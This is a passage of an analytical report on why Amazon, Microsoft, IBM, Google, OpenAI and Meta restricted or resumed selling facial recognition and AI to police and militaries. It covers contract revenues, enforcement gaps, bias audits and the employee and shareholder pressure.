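The system also closely fits the wording of the clause. The St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department's *Saint Louis Mugshot Recognition Technology (SMRT)* (2025) describes a "facial comparison technology" that checks pictures of suspects against arrest photographs. According to the department's *Mugshot Recognition* (2024), officers use the system "in active criminal investigations to create investigative leads". If Rekognition does the comparing, a police department has used face comparison in a criminal investigation, which is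 enough to breach the clause. But the department wrote these descriptions years after the search, so they do not establish which software was running in 2021.

The St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department may not have been Amazon's direct customer. It reaches the system through a subscription with REJIS, a regional supplier of computing to justice agencies, and the St. Louis Fusion Center, where agencies share intelligence, maintains the system. Either of those bodies may have held the AWS account. Since Amazon's clause does not mention intermediaries, Amazon or the supplier could argue that no police department was the customer, though that argument would be weak when a detective had uploaded the picture himself.

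So far these are allegations. Gatlin sued the officers, the city and the county in January 2025 and added AWS only in August 2026. His amended complaint alleges that Amazon developed the facial recognition system and that the system was defective. In October 2025 a magistrate judge let most of the challenged claims against the city and one officer proceed, including a claim that the city had failed to train its officers. Biometric Update notes that she had to accept Gatlin's properly pleaded facts as true at that stage. AWS was not yet a defendant, and her ruling did not settle any question about Amazon's software.

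AWS responded that police departments may use Rekognition for other purposes. It said it did not know "exactly how the St. Louis Police Department chose to use Rekognition", because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. It promised to investigate anything that emerges from the litigation. The wording implies that the department used Rekognition for something, although AWS did not say outright that the department was a customer.

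If Gatlin is right about the software, his arrest would be by far the strongest evidence that police broke the moratorium. But the court may never rule on whether the detectives broke Amazon's terms, because Gatlin is suing over what happened to him and is not a party to Amazon's contract with its customers. The case could end in a settlement, or in a finding about the detectives that doesn't address those terms.

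### The Israeli military's photographs

The largest reported use of Rekognition by a state involves an army, which the police moratorium does not cover. According to Biometric Update's summary of a Guardian investigation, an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition. The department keeps extensive databases on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Its records include family details, work permits, checkpoint crossings and millions of identity-card photographs, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon*.

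The leaked files do not establish that a Rekognition match led to any particular detention, or what accuracy threshold the military applied. It is also unclear whether the upload included pictures that soldiers took at checkpoints in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* says Israel reportedly used the software early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants. The Israeli military declined to comment on services related to operational needs.

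Amazon does have rules that could apply to an army. AWS's Responsible AI Policy bars every customer from using its AI services for unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification. But AWS last updated that policy in January 2025, about a year after the upload, so its current text doesn't show whether the upload broke the rules of the time. The broader Acceptable Use Policy, dating from July 2021, was already in force then and prohibited illegal activity and violations of other people's rights. To prove a breach of either policy, someone would have to show that the military's surveillance was unlawful or violated rights, and people would disagree about which law to apply. Proving a breach of the police moratorium doesn't require showing either. A detective would break it by comparing one suspect's face with a set of mug shots, even in a lawful search.

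Amazon might not have been able to act even on a clear breach. Under its ordinary terms, AWS can investigate a suspected violation and remove or disable whatever is causing it. Project Nimbus, whose stated goal, according to Responsible Statecraft, is to move Israeli ministries' information systems to the public cloud, may take that power away. It reportedly bars Amazon from cutting off government and military customers.

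Biometric Update, citing the Guardian's earlier reporting, says Israel negotiated this protection partly because it expected the companies to come under pressure over alleged human rights violations. Israel signed the deal in 2021, a year after public pressure had helped push Amazon into the police moratorium. Israel was a large enough customer to negotiate protection against a similar decision in advance, which no American police department seems to have done.

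The contract's exceptions and the applicable laws remain unclear, so Amazon may still have a lawful way to suspend one application. No one has reported that it has tried.

### IBM and Microsoft

The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for a biometrics platform that included facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment. The letter making that commitment referred to "general purpose" products, and a system for one government client is arguably not one. Many people who read the letter would have thought that IBM had given up helping police match faces, but the wording ruled out much less.

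Microsoft's earlier approach to the Drug Enforcement Administration was not a breach either. The emails the ACLU obtained end eighteen months before Microsoft made its promise and concern a federal agency that the promise never covered.

Microsoft's most informative case involved its cloud services rather than facial recognition. In 2025 the company faced allegations that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store communications collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. In May Microsoft said it could not see into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud operations. In September it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions, and Brad Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the allegations.

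Microsoft had reached this conclusion without opening the customer's files. According to Biometric Update, its investigators used the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages to determine how much Azure storage the ministry used and how it used AI services. Without listening to a recorded phone call, investigators can learn from an invoice how much of a service a client bought, and they may learn from emails between engineers and the client what the client hoped to do with it.

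Amazon has reason to try the same method. When the Guardian asked about the photographs, AWS said it had no visibility into customers' workloads. But the Guardian reported that the military department had told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted Rekognition for a facial recognition project, and that soldiers had worked from AWS's Tel Aviv offices while exploring such uses in Gaza. AWS called the visits routine customer engagement. If the reporting is accurate, Amazon's own correspondence probably contains some record of the intended use, which Amazon could find without looking at the photographs.

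Microsoft did not cut off US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) when similar questions arose in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire* describes leaked documents showing that ICE had tripled its data on Azure in about six months, to 1,400 terabytes, and appeared to be using Microsoft's AI tools to search and analyse it. Microsoft replied that it did not think ICE was conducting mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. According to No Azure for Apartheid, a group of protesting Microsoft workers, the company also said it could not see what kind of data ICE was storing.

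Those two answers are hard to reconcile, because a company that cannot tell what data a customer holds has little basis for a belief about how the customer uses it. By then Microsoft also knew from its Israeli investigation that it could use business records to test such a belief, yet the statement it gave PC Gamer does not mention an investigation of ICE.

The ICE documents do not show a breach of Microsoft's police ban. They do not specify what ICE was storing, and ICE is a federal agency, so the clause on state and local police would not apply to it. Microsoft's wider restrictions on identifying people are more relevant, but applying them would require evidence that ICE was using Microsoft's tools to recognise faces.

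### What a cloud company can see

A cloud provider may have "no visibility" in the sense that it doesn't open a customer's files, but still know who the customer is, which services it pays for and how heavily it uses them. Rekognition customers own the numerical descriptions of faces, which AWS generally stores, searches and deletes at their direction. Each search is a request from a particular account to a named function, so Amazon should be able to find out which accounts run face searches and how often.

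Amazon would have much more trouble finding out why police ran a search, which decides whether the missing-persons exception applies. The exception made the moratorium easier to defend in public, but it also made it harder to enforce. The simplest safeguard would be to switch off face comparison for every police account, but that would also stop detectives from using it to find missing children.

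AWS's policy requires customers to provide information on request about their intended uses and their compliance. But as Biometric Update points out, the published rules don't show whether AWS does its own audits of military customers, or what it does to check that their surveillance respects human rights.

A provider has legitimate reasons not to inspect what customers do with its services. A hospital or a bank would not rent storage from a company that read its files, and a government would be even less likely to. But not checking also benefits the provider, because it can truthfully say it is unaware of any violation and avoids having to drop a customer or explain why it didn't.

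Resellers and shared systems further separate the provider from the user. Microsoft supplies ICE through partners, and the St. Louis police access their mug shot system through a subscription with another body. In such arrangements, the organisation that accepts the terms may not be the one that runs the searches.

### How much the cases prove

These cases show a gap between what the public heard in 2020 and what the companies' rules prevent. Nobody outside the companies knows how many police departments have access to Rekognition or Microsoft's software, or how many searches they run, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often police break the rules.

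The cases also came to light by chance. Gatlin's public defender learned that the police had used facial recognition from a mention in a police report. Amazon's name first appeared in the lawsuit five years after his arrest. The Washington Post found that only seven states have laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they have used the technology. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 kept records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the software's suggestions, and 15 of those had arrested people without independent evidence. The figures show how much misuse can stay hidden until someone asks for the records, but they cover facial recognition in general and don't give a rate for Amazon's product.

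A shortage of known breaches is poor evidence of compliance. Most police departments may have read Amazon's terms and obeyed them, or many may never have bought Rekognition, but a department that quietly broke the rule would look the same from outside.

The moratoria remain in place as written limits on what Amazon and Microsoft will knowingly sell to police, and no court has found a breach. Police could still buy facial recognition from other suppliers. Clearview AI, which built its database from billions of collected images, claimed in a pitch to potential investors that 3,100 US police departments used its tools, more than a sixth of the country's law enforcement agencies. The moratoria may also have reduced Amazon's and Microsoft's sales less than the 2020 announcements implied, because they largely did not apply to federal and military customers and relied on police customers to follow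 the rules with little checking.

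## What the contracts were worth

Amazon gave up very little money when it stopped selling face comparison to the police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of its first law enforcement customers, paid $400 to load 305,000 booking photographs and then $6 a month, according to an email the ACLU obtained, which the Associated Press described in WHYY's *ACLU: Amazon shouldn't sell face-recognition tech to police*. An article in the Daily Herald gave the figures as about $700 and $7 a month. Deputies used the system about 20 times a day, so even at $7 a month each search cost just over a cent.

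At that rate, the county paid $84 for a year of searches. Amazon reported AWS sales of about $45 billion for 2020. If all of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States had paid the same monthly fee, AWS would have earned about $1.5 million a year from them. Amazon may not have lost the county's $84, since its moratorium may not cover a sheriff's office.

### A small market with other suppliers

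Orlando's police force was the other member of Amazon's pilot programme, Detrick (2018) reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*. It may have paid nothing. Using Orlando's records, the ACLU of Massachusetts described in Privacy SOS's *Documents shed light on how Amazon is shaping public discourse about Rekognition* how Amazon used credits to supply police at reduced or no cost. The city cancelled its second trial in July 2019. It had never got the software to work consistently with its cameras in 15 months, according to Samsel (2019) in *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon*. Amazon had thus lost one of its two publicised police customers almost a year before the moratorium.

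Nobody outside Amazon knows how many others there were. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reported interest from agencies in California and Arizona, but could not establish how many governments had bought the product. Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS and now runs Amazon, said in a September 2019 interview, published in Frontline's *Andy Jassy*, that "we don't have a large number of police departments" using the technology and that he didn't think Amazon knew the total. Jassy was facing hostile questions about surveillance and had a reason to make the police business sound small, but the bills suggest that it was small.

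Amazon may still have hoped to earn more than these bills show. Privacy SOS argued that Amazon was following Silicon Valley's usual plan of selling cheaply, taking over the market and raising prices later. If so, $6 a month was an introductory price, and the moratorium cost Amazon the revenue it would have earned at the later, higher price.

Clearview AI's sales give a rough idea of how much that could have been. Biometric Update reported that Clearview had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was not yet profitable. If Clearview serves more than a sixth of US law enforcement agencies, as it claims, and every other agency paid the same average price, the whole market would bring in less than $100 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of AWS's sales in 2020. The estimate is crude because the revenue and customer figures may come from different years and Clearview has customers outside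 local policing, but even a market ten times that size would equal only about 2 per cent of AWS's sales.

Police were already buying from other companies, and most of those companies went on selling. NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix, iOmniscient and Clearview said they would keep their police customers, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at Gartner, told CNN that the three large companies were innovators but "not very significant players" in this market. He said facial recognition was the specialists' "bread and butter". Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* cited a Georgetown researcher who said that companies most people have never heard of hold most of the police contracts.

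IBM had little to lose, like Microsoft, which had no police sales. The Express Tribune repeated a CNBC report that IBM's facial recognition business did not generate significant revenue, and Consumer Reports noted that it trailed its competitors.

Since then, the market has not become obviously more attractive. Detroit's police department bought its first system from DataWorks Plus for $1 million in 2017 and had spent $2,373,084.30 on the technology by 2022, according to BridgeDetroit. It has spent nothing since, partly because it can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches. It also searches far less often. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* lists 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules it adopted in 2024, when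 the city settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest.

Detroit and Washington County illustrate why police facial recognition brings in little money for a company the size of Amazon. A force that searches constantly, as Washington County's did, can do so for a few dollars a month at Amazon's prices, and a force that has been sued, as Detroit's was, may hardly search at all. Detroit is only one city, though, and Washington County's deputies would have run its nine searches in about half a day.

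The small sums explain why Amazon could keep its moratorium better than why it began one. In the Frontline interview, nine months before the moratorium, Jassy defended selling to the police and called withholding modern technology from them "the wrong optimization". Police sales were already tiny then, so something other than revenue changed Amazon's position in June 2020. But the small sums made the moratorium easier to keep, because probably few people at Amazon had sales targets that depended on ending it.

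### Ceilings, obligations and payments

The published figures for military contracts are much larger, but most of them are not income. A contract's ceiling is the most the customer may spend under it. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, and a payment is money the supplier has received. Many contracts also include options, which are further work the customer can choose to order.

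Even in a small deal, a contract's stated value can be far higher than the amount the agency has committed. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* reported that ICE's September 2025 contract for Clearview's software was worth $9.2 million, but the agency obligated $3.75 million up front, about 41 per cent. Counting the full $9.2 million as Clearview's income that autumn would have overstated ICE's commitment.

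### Project Maven and the Pentagon's cloud

Project Maven is the only case in which outsiders have seen what a company expected to earn. Google declined to renew this drone-footage contract in 2018 after its staff protested. It had worked on the project through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal the deal.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in a September 2017 email that The Intercept obtained, Aileen Black, who worked on winning Pentagon contracts for Google, put the total deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over the next 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". HotHardware's *Controversial Google Project Maven Pentagon AI Drone Defense Contract* reproduced the message.

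Most coverage treated the $250 million as Google's expected annual revenue, and The Intercept said Google's business development staff expected that much. But "spend" in Black's sentence could mean the Pentagon's whole budget for the programme, which Google would have shared with other contractors. In the initial deal, Google was to receive $15 million out of $25 million to $30 million, or 50 to 60 per cent. The same share of $250 million would be $125 million to $150 million a year.

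Google did not lose all of this income when it left Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that a later contractor on the project would go on using Google's cloud servers for some of the work, so Google could still charge for the servers after it stopped building the image-recognition system.

The emails also described Maven as "directly related" to a larger cloud computing contract worth billions of dollars, VentureBeat (2018) reported. The Intercept guessed that this was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan to move much of the Pentagon's computing to a single commercial cloud. JEDI was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. Microsoft won the contract a year later, and Amazon challenged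 the award in court. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, so no company ever received the $10 billion.

The Pentagon then divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, giving them places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion to mid-2028. The four companies compete for individual orders, so none is guaranteed a quarter of the total. An even split of the full ceiling over those five and a half years would give each company about $400 million a year.

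### The awards of 2025

The Pentagon's contracts for AI models are smaller than its cloud contracts. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. OpenAI had received its award a month before the others. The four contracts would reach their combined ceiling only if the office used all its options on each of them, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) gives their length as two years, so each company could earn an average of at most $100 million a year.

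The contracts were large relative to the Pentagon's AI budget. The Pentagon had asked Congress for about $1.8 billion for AI in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and the four awards together could reach $400 million a year, more than a fifth of that. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but that covers drones and other vehicles, and most of it would not go to companies that sell language models. A budget request is also further from actual income than a contract ceiling is, because Congress may not grant it.

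The awards were small for the suppliers. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. The entire $200 million would be at most 1 per cent of that if the Pentagon spent it all in one year, or 0.5 per cent a year if it spread the money evenly over two. The table compares the annual amounts with the revenue of the business that would have earned them.

| Income | Kind of figure | Amount per year | Revenue for comparison | Share |
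|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition in Washington County | Bill | $84 | AWS, 2020: about $45 billion | About 0.0000002% |
| All US police at Clearview's average price | Estimate | Under $100 million | AWS, 2020: about $45 billion | About 0.2% |
| Project Maven | Sales forecast | Up to $250 million | Google's cloud business, early 2018: about $4 billion a year | Up to 6% |
| Google's July 2025 award | Ceiling | $100 million | Google's cloud business, 2024: about $43 billion | About 0.2% |
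| OpenAI's 2025 award | Ceiling | $100 million | OpenAI, 2025: over $20 billion annualised | Under 0.5% |
| OpenAI's 2025 award | Ceiling | $100 million | OpenAI, 2023: about $2 billion annualised | 5% |

OpenAI appears twice because the usual comparison uses the wrong year. The company dropped its "military and warfare" ban in January 2024, when it was about a tenth of its 2025 size, so a contract of this kind would have looked ten times as important to the people who rewrote the policy. Still, the Pentagon did not award the contract until 17 months later, and 5 per cent is modest for a company whose revenue tripled during 2024 without it.

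Google's figures count more strongly against the idea that direct income drove the reversals. In 2018 Google walked away from a programme that its sales staff thought could bring in as much as 6 per cent of its cloud revenue. In February 2025 it deleted its pledges, and five months later it won an award worth at most 0.2 per cent. If Google had been weighing its principles against income from individual contracts, it should have dropped the principles when a contract could have brought in a larger share of revenue. In 2025 its executives may have expected far more income from later business than from the July award, but that claim needs separate evidence.

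### What a contract leads to

A better version of the revenue explanation counts everything that a first contract makes possible. A supplier that wants to work on the Pentagon's classified networks needs security approvals, cleared staff and computers kept apart from its public service. These cost a lot to set up, but a company that has them can bid for work that most of its rivals can't. Defence contractors may also build the supplier's model into their products, and officials elsewhere in government may be more willing to buy from a company that the military already uses. On this account, more of the value lies in this later business than in the $200 million itself.

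Black's 2017 email is good evidence that salespeople think this way, since she mentioned the Pentagon's move to the cloud in the same message as Maven's budget. More recently, xAI announced its Pentagon award and, at the same time, that its products were available to "every federal government department, agency, or office", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The award did not necessarily cause the wider access, but xAI plainly wanted customers to connect the two. Google's military business has also continued to grow since its first award, and in 2026 it signed a further Pentagon deal despite strong opposition from its employees, as Fortune (2026) reported.

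This version also explains why a police ban costs a company so much less than a military ban. American police departments buy separately, and a department that Amazon turns away has no cloud contract worth billions to award to someone else. The Pentagon has such contracts, so refusing it one product might affect a bid for another. Amazon and Microsoft have kept their police moratoria while holding places on JWCC, so the Pentagon does not seem to punish suppliers for refusing the police.

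But up to the summer of 2025, a company could restrict what the military did with its technology and still sell to the military, and several did. Google won its place on JWCC in 2022 while its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance were fully in force. OpenAI got the first of the 2025 awards while it still banned the use of its models for weapons. Anthropic received the same contract ceiling as its rivals without giving up its own limits on military use. The dispute over those limits, and the losses Anthropic claims, came later.

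OpenAI's original ban, read literally, ruled out any Pentagon contract, so OpenAI had to change or reinterpret it before entering the market. Market access therefore explains OpenAI's reversal fairly well, but it explains Google's poorly because Google was already in the market and its pledges applied to only part of it. Google may have feared that the pledges would hurt its future bids, particularly for classified work, but no contract record shows the Pentagon rejecting Google because of them.

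The argument is also hard to test. Access has no published price, so its supporters can always say that the future contracts were large enough to justify the decision. It can be tested only by checking which restrictions companies drop. If access is the motive, companies should remove the clauses that disqualify them from bidding and keep the rest. OpenAI fits that prediction because it removed its military ban but kept its weapons ban, whereas Google deleted clauses that had not disqualified it.

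### Meta's free model

Meta charges no licence fee for Llama and may earn no other income from some military uses of the model. On the day Meta announced the exemption, Lockheed Martin (2024) said it had put Llama inside LMText Navigator, a tool for processing large quantities of text that more than 40,000 of its American employees were already using. The tool can run on Lockheed's own premises, in which case Meta wouldn't earn money from renting out computers. Any cloud income from government use of Llama would go to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which host the model and which Clegg had named as partners.

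Meta must therefore benefit in some other way. Clegg said in Lockheed's announcement that such uses would "help establish U.S. open-source standards in the global race for AI leadership". A company can profit from a standard without charging for it. If contractors train their engineers on Llama and build their tools around it, outside programmers find its faults and improve it, and Meta gets the improvements free for its own products, which also use Llama. Competitors also find it harder to charge high prices for similar models. But Meta would have gained the same benefits if hospitals and banks had adopted Llama, so they don't explain why it needed the Pentagon in particular.

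Official favour is a more specific benefit. In 2024 politicians were arguing over whether companies should be allowed to release powerful models openly, and Meta could point to the American military as a user that depended on open release. Meta also found military business that does pay. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to develop headsets for soldiers. The announcement came six months after the Llama exemption, which may have helped Meta get the deal. But Meta could have signed it without changing Llama's terms, because the exemption covered the model and the headsets are hardware.

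### What executives expected to earn

A company deciding whether to keep a restriction cares about what it will lose in future, but contract records list only what a government has already agreed to buy. They omit bids that a company never made because its own policy forbade them. Maven is cited so often partly because leaked revenue estimates are rare. Outsiders have no comparable email in which someone at OpenAI, Meta or Google estimated, in 2024 or 2025, what lifting a military restriction would bring in.

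Neither figure for the contract's value is a record of what Google was paid. The $250 million a year comes from a leaked forecast by Black, whose job was to win Pentagon contracts and who therefore had reason to be optimistic about them. Greene gave the $9 million figure when she was trying to calm an angry workforce.

Subcontracts hide more of the money. Google worked on Maven under ECS Federal, so a search for Google among the Pentagon's direct suppliers could have missed the deal. The same problem affects any model the military gets through a contractor's product or another company's cloud. Amazon's income from police is no easier to trace. Amazon doesn't report Rekognition's sales separately, and the Washington County bill became public only because the ACLU requested the county's emails.

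## Staff, shareholders, auditors and public opinion

Money cannot explain why Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, so the next possible explanation is the risk to its reputation. Much of the evidence on this risk consists of error rates and counts of signatures, votes, resignations and arrests.

### The audits

Researchers had known for decades that facial recognition worked better on some groups than on others, but in 2018 critics got error rates for named products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and China's Face++ could tell from a photograph whether someone was male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

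| Software | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the sample but at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, Buolamwini and Gebru also checked the South African portraits separately, and the pattern held. But they tested gender classification, not face matching, so their results don't show how often software would mistake a woman for a criminal suspect.

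Amazon was not in that first audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) used the same portraits to test Amazon's software and that of a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's error rate was 8.66 per cent overall and 31.37 per cent for darker-skinned women. Within seven months of the first audit, the error rates of the three products it had tested fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. Public embarrassment may have prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so there is no record of how fast companies improved without it.

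The ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition on the task that mattered to the police, searching arrest photographs for a matching face. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, described the test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the software and searched them for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5 per cent.

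The ACLU's searches involved more than 13 million comparisons and wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, or about one for every 480,000 comparisons. A system can have a tiny error rate per comparison and still wrongly match one person in twenty. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were wrongly matched, against one in 25 white members, though 28 cases are too few to measure the gap precisely.

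Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the similarity score needed for a match at the default 80 per cent, although Amazon recommended 99 per cent for law enforcement. It also argued that a mug shot collection with many people of colour would produce more false matches for members of colour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts this exchange, including the ACLU's reply that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance was dangerous in itself. Amazon's objection is a good one about how accurate Rekognition could be, but the ACLU was showing what a police department would get if it never changed the settings.

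Some critics did not think better accuracy would be enough. In a June 2018 letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, Buolamwini wrote that even "completely flawless" software would not reduce the potential for abuse of marginalised communities.

### What newer tests find

These audits are now out of date. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs the most thorough current tests, on algorithms that companies submit voluntarily. According to the Federation of American Scientists, errors in matching a mug shot against a large collection of others fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. With a collection of 1.6 million, the best system returned a false match in about one in 300 searches for people who were not in it, and missed about one in 2,000 people who were.

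Error rates still differ widely between groups. In one-to-one tests, the ten best systems falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, on average, and women 4.6 times as often as men. The chief scientist of one facial recognition company said he saw only about a 1.5-fold difference between races in practice.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from one-to-many searches. At the low end, false-positive rates are no more than three times those of Eastern European women, while at the high end, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high. NIST warns against applying these figures to other databases because the number of people from each group affects the result. Its test collection held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more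 chances to err, but that alone could hardly produce a 200-fold gap. The choice of software also matters. In its 2019 study, NIST found that the algorithms with the most equal results were also among the most accurate.

A cutoff may not protect suspects either. NIST distinguishes automated uses, such as boarding an aircraft, from police investigations, in which the software ranks the most similar faces and a person judges them. Without a cutoff, a search for a culprit who isn't in the database still produces a list, and everyone on it is innocent. Police photographs also tend to be much worse than those in NIST's tests. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the leading system for mug shots missed about one correct match in 500 when searching mug shots, but about one in 30 when searching visa photographs for a face photographed at a kiosk. A surveillance still can be harder to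 match than either.

If poor accuracy had been the only reason for the moratoria, Amazon and Microsoft could have cited this progress in software and test results as a reason to end them. Neither has done so, which suggests that an accuracy audit can help start a restriction without determining how long it lasts.

### Why nobody audits the military in this way

Anyone could repeat the ACLU's test because Amazon sold the same service to the public, arrest photographs were available, and the identities of members of Congress were public. A researcher who disputed the confidence cutoff could rerun the test with a different one.

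Outsiders can't audit a classified military system. They can question ChatGPT or download Llama, but they can't see which version an intelligence unit uses, what documents the unit gives the model or what analysts do with the answers. They also lack the correct answers to compare with the model's. If a model helped select a building for a strike, a researcher would need secret intelligence to know whether the choice was a mistake. Even if the public model did very badly in a test, the company could say that the military version was different.

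### Pressure on Amazon

Opposition to Rekognition was well organised two years before the moratorium, but Amazon kept selling it. By July 2018, according to Snow, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics, over 150,000 members of the public, and some of Amazon's own employees and shareholders had asked the company to stop supplying governments. CNN's *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren't going away* (2019) put the number of these employees in the hundreds.

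Shareholders then voted on two proposals in May 2019. One asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to human rights violations. The other asked only for an independent study of the risks. Open MIC, which organised the proposal for a study, said that Amazon had made many legal attempts to keep it off the ballot. Even a majority vote for either proposal would not have bound the board, according to the BBC's *Amazon defeated Rekognition revolt by a large margin*.

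| Meeting | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stop sales to governments unless an evaluation clears the software | 2.42% |
| 2019 | Independent study of Rekognition | 27.55% |
| 2022 | Independent study of Rekognition | 40.69% |
| 2022 | Report on how Amazon checks its customers | 40.3% |
| Apparently 2023 | Independent study of Rekognition | 37.48% |
| Apparently 2024 | Report on how Amazon checks its customers | 16.79% |

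The 2019 percentages come from GeekWire, which noted that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, owned or controlled about 16 per cent of the shares. If he voted all of them against, excluding them would raise support for the study to about 36 per cent but barely change support for the proposal to stop sales. A fair number of investors were willing to ask for information, but almost none were willing to give up the business.

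More than 7,600 Amazon employees backed a climate proposal at the same meeting, compared with the hundreds who had opposed Rekognition. Even with that much staff support, the climate proposal failed, with about 30 per cent of the shareholder vote.

Investor support for a study was highest in 2022, two years after Amazon stopped the sales. One supporter, EFG Asset Management, thought the indefinite moratorium acknowledged the risks but left open what Amazon would do if Congress never legislated, according to PRI's *AMAZON.COM, INC*, a page from an investor network's database. The proposal on customer checks also did well that year, according to ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot*. The later figures, also from PRI's database, are for a Rekognition study and customer due diligence.

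By 2025 Amazon's shareholders were no longer voting on facial recognition, though two proposals about the oversight of AI each got between 10 and 11 per cent of the vote (Amazon, *Form 8-K*, 2025). Amazon (2026) put four shareholder proposals to its next meeting, and PRI records that some investors campaigned against directors whom they blamed for leaving other proposals off the ballot. Another proposal in PRI's database raised the Israeli government's use of Amazon's cloud, so investors were still interested in surveillance. But Amazon kept its moratorium after the votes about Rekognition had ended, so it did not need a large annual protest from shareholders to do so.

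Amazon resisted two years of letters, audits and votes, then announced its moratorium 16 days after George Floyd's murder, during the protests that followed. Two days before the announcement, IBM had left the facial recognition business and Democrats had introduced their police reform bill, so Amazon could have been responding to the protests, to a competitor's exit or to the prospect of regulation. The protests probably influenced both IBM and the Democrats.

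The earlier campaign may still have mattered, because it had already connected Rekognition with racial bias and false arrest, so journalists knew why Amazon was relevant when the protests began. If so, the audits were a necessary part of the explanation, even though Amazon dismissed them at the time. But no public record shows what Amazon's executives discussed that fortnight.

The specialist suppliers NEC and Clearview AI kept their police customers through the same protests, so public anger alone was not enough to make companies stop selling facial recognition to police. The companies that did stop had famous brands and little police revenue, while the specialists had less to fear from consumers and more to lose from stopping. Because the two groups differed in both ways, this comparison cannot separate the effect of consumer pressure from that of police revenue.

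### The revolt over Project Maven

Google's employees had much more success in 2018, when they objected to the company's drone-footage contract. In April, Shane and Wakabayashi reported in The New York Times that more than 3,100 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, just under 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. In May, Conger reported in Gizmodo that about a dozen employees were resigning.

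Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told staff on 1 June that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google published its AI principles six days later. This sequence is better evidence of influence than the one at Amazon because the demand was specific, it came from people Google needed, and the company conceded much of it within weeks. However, Google let the existing contract continue, and its principles still allowed other military work.

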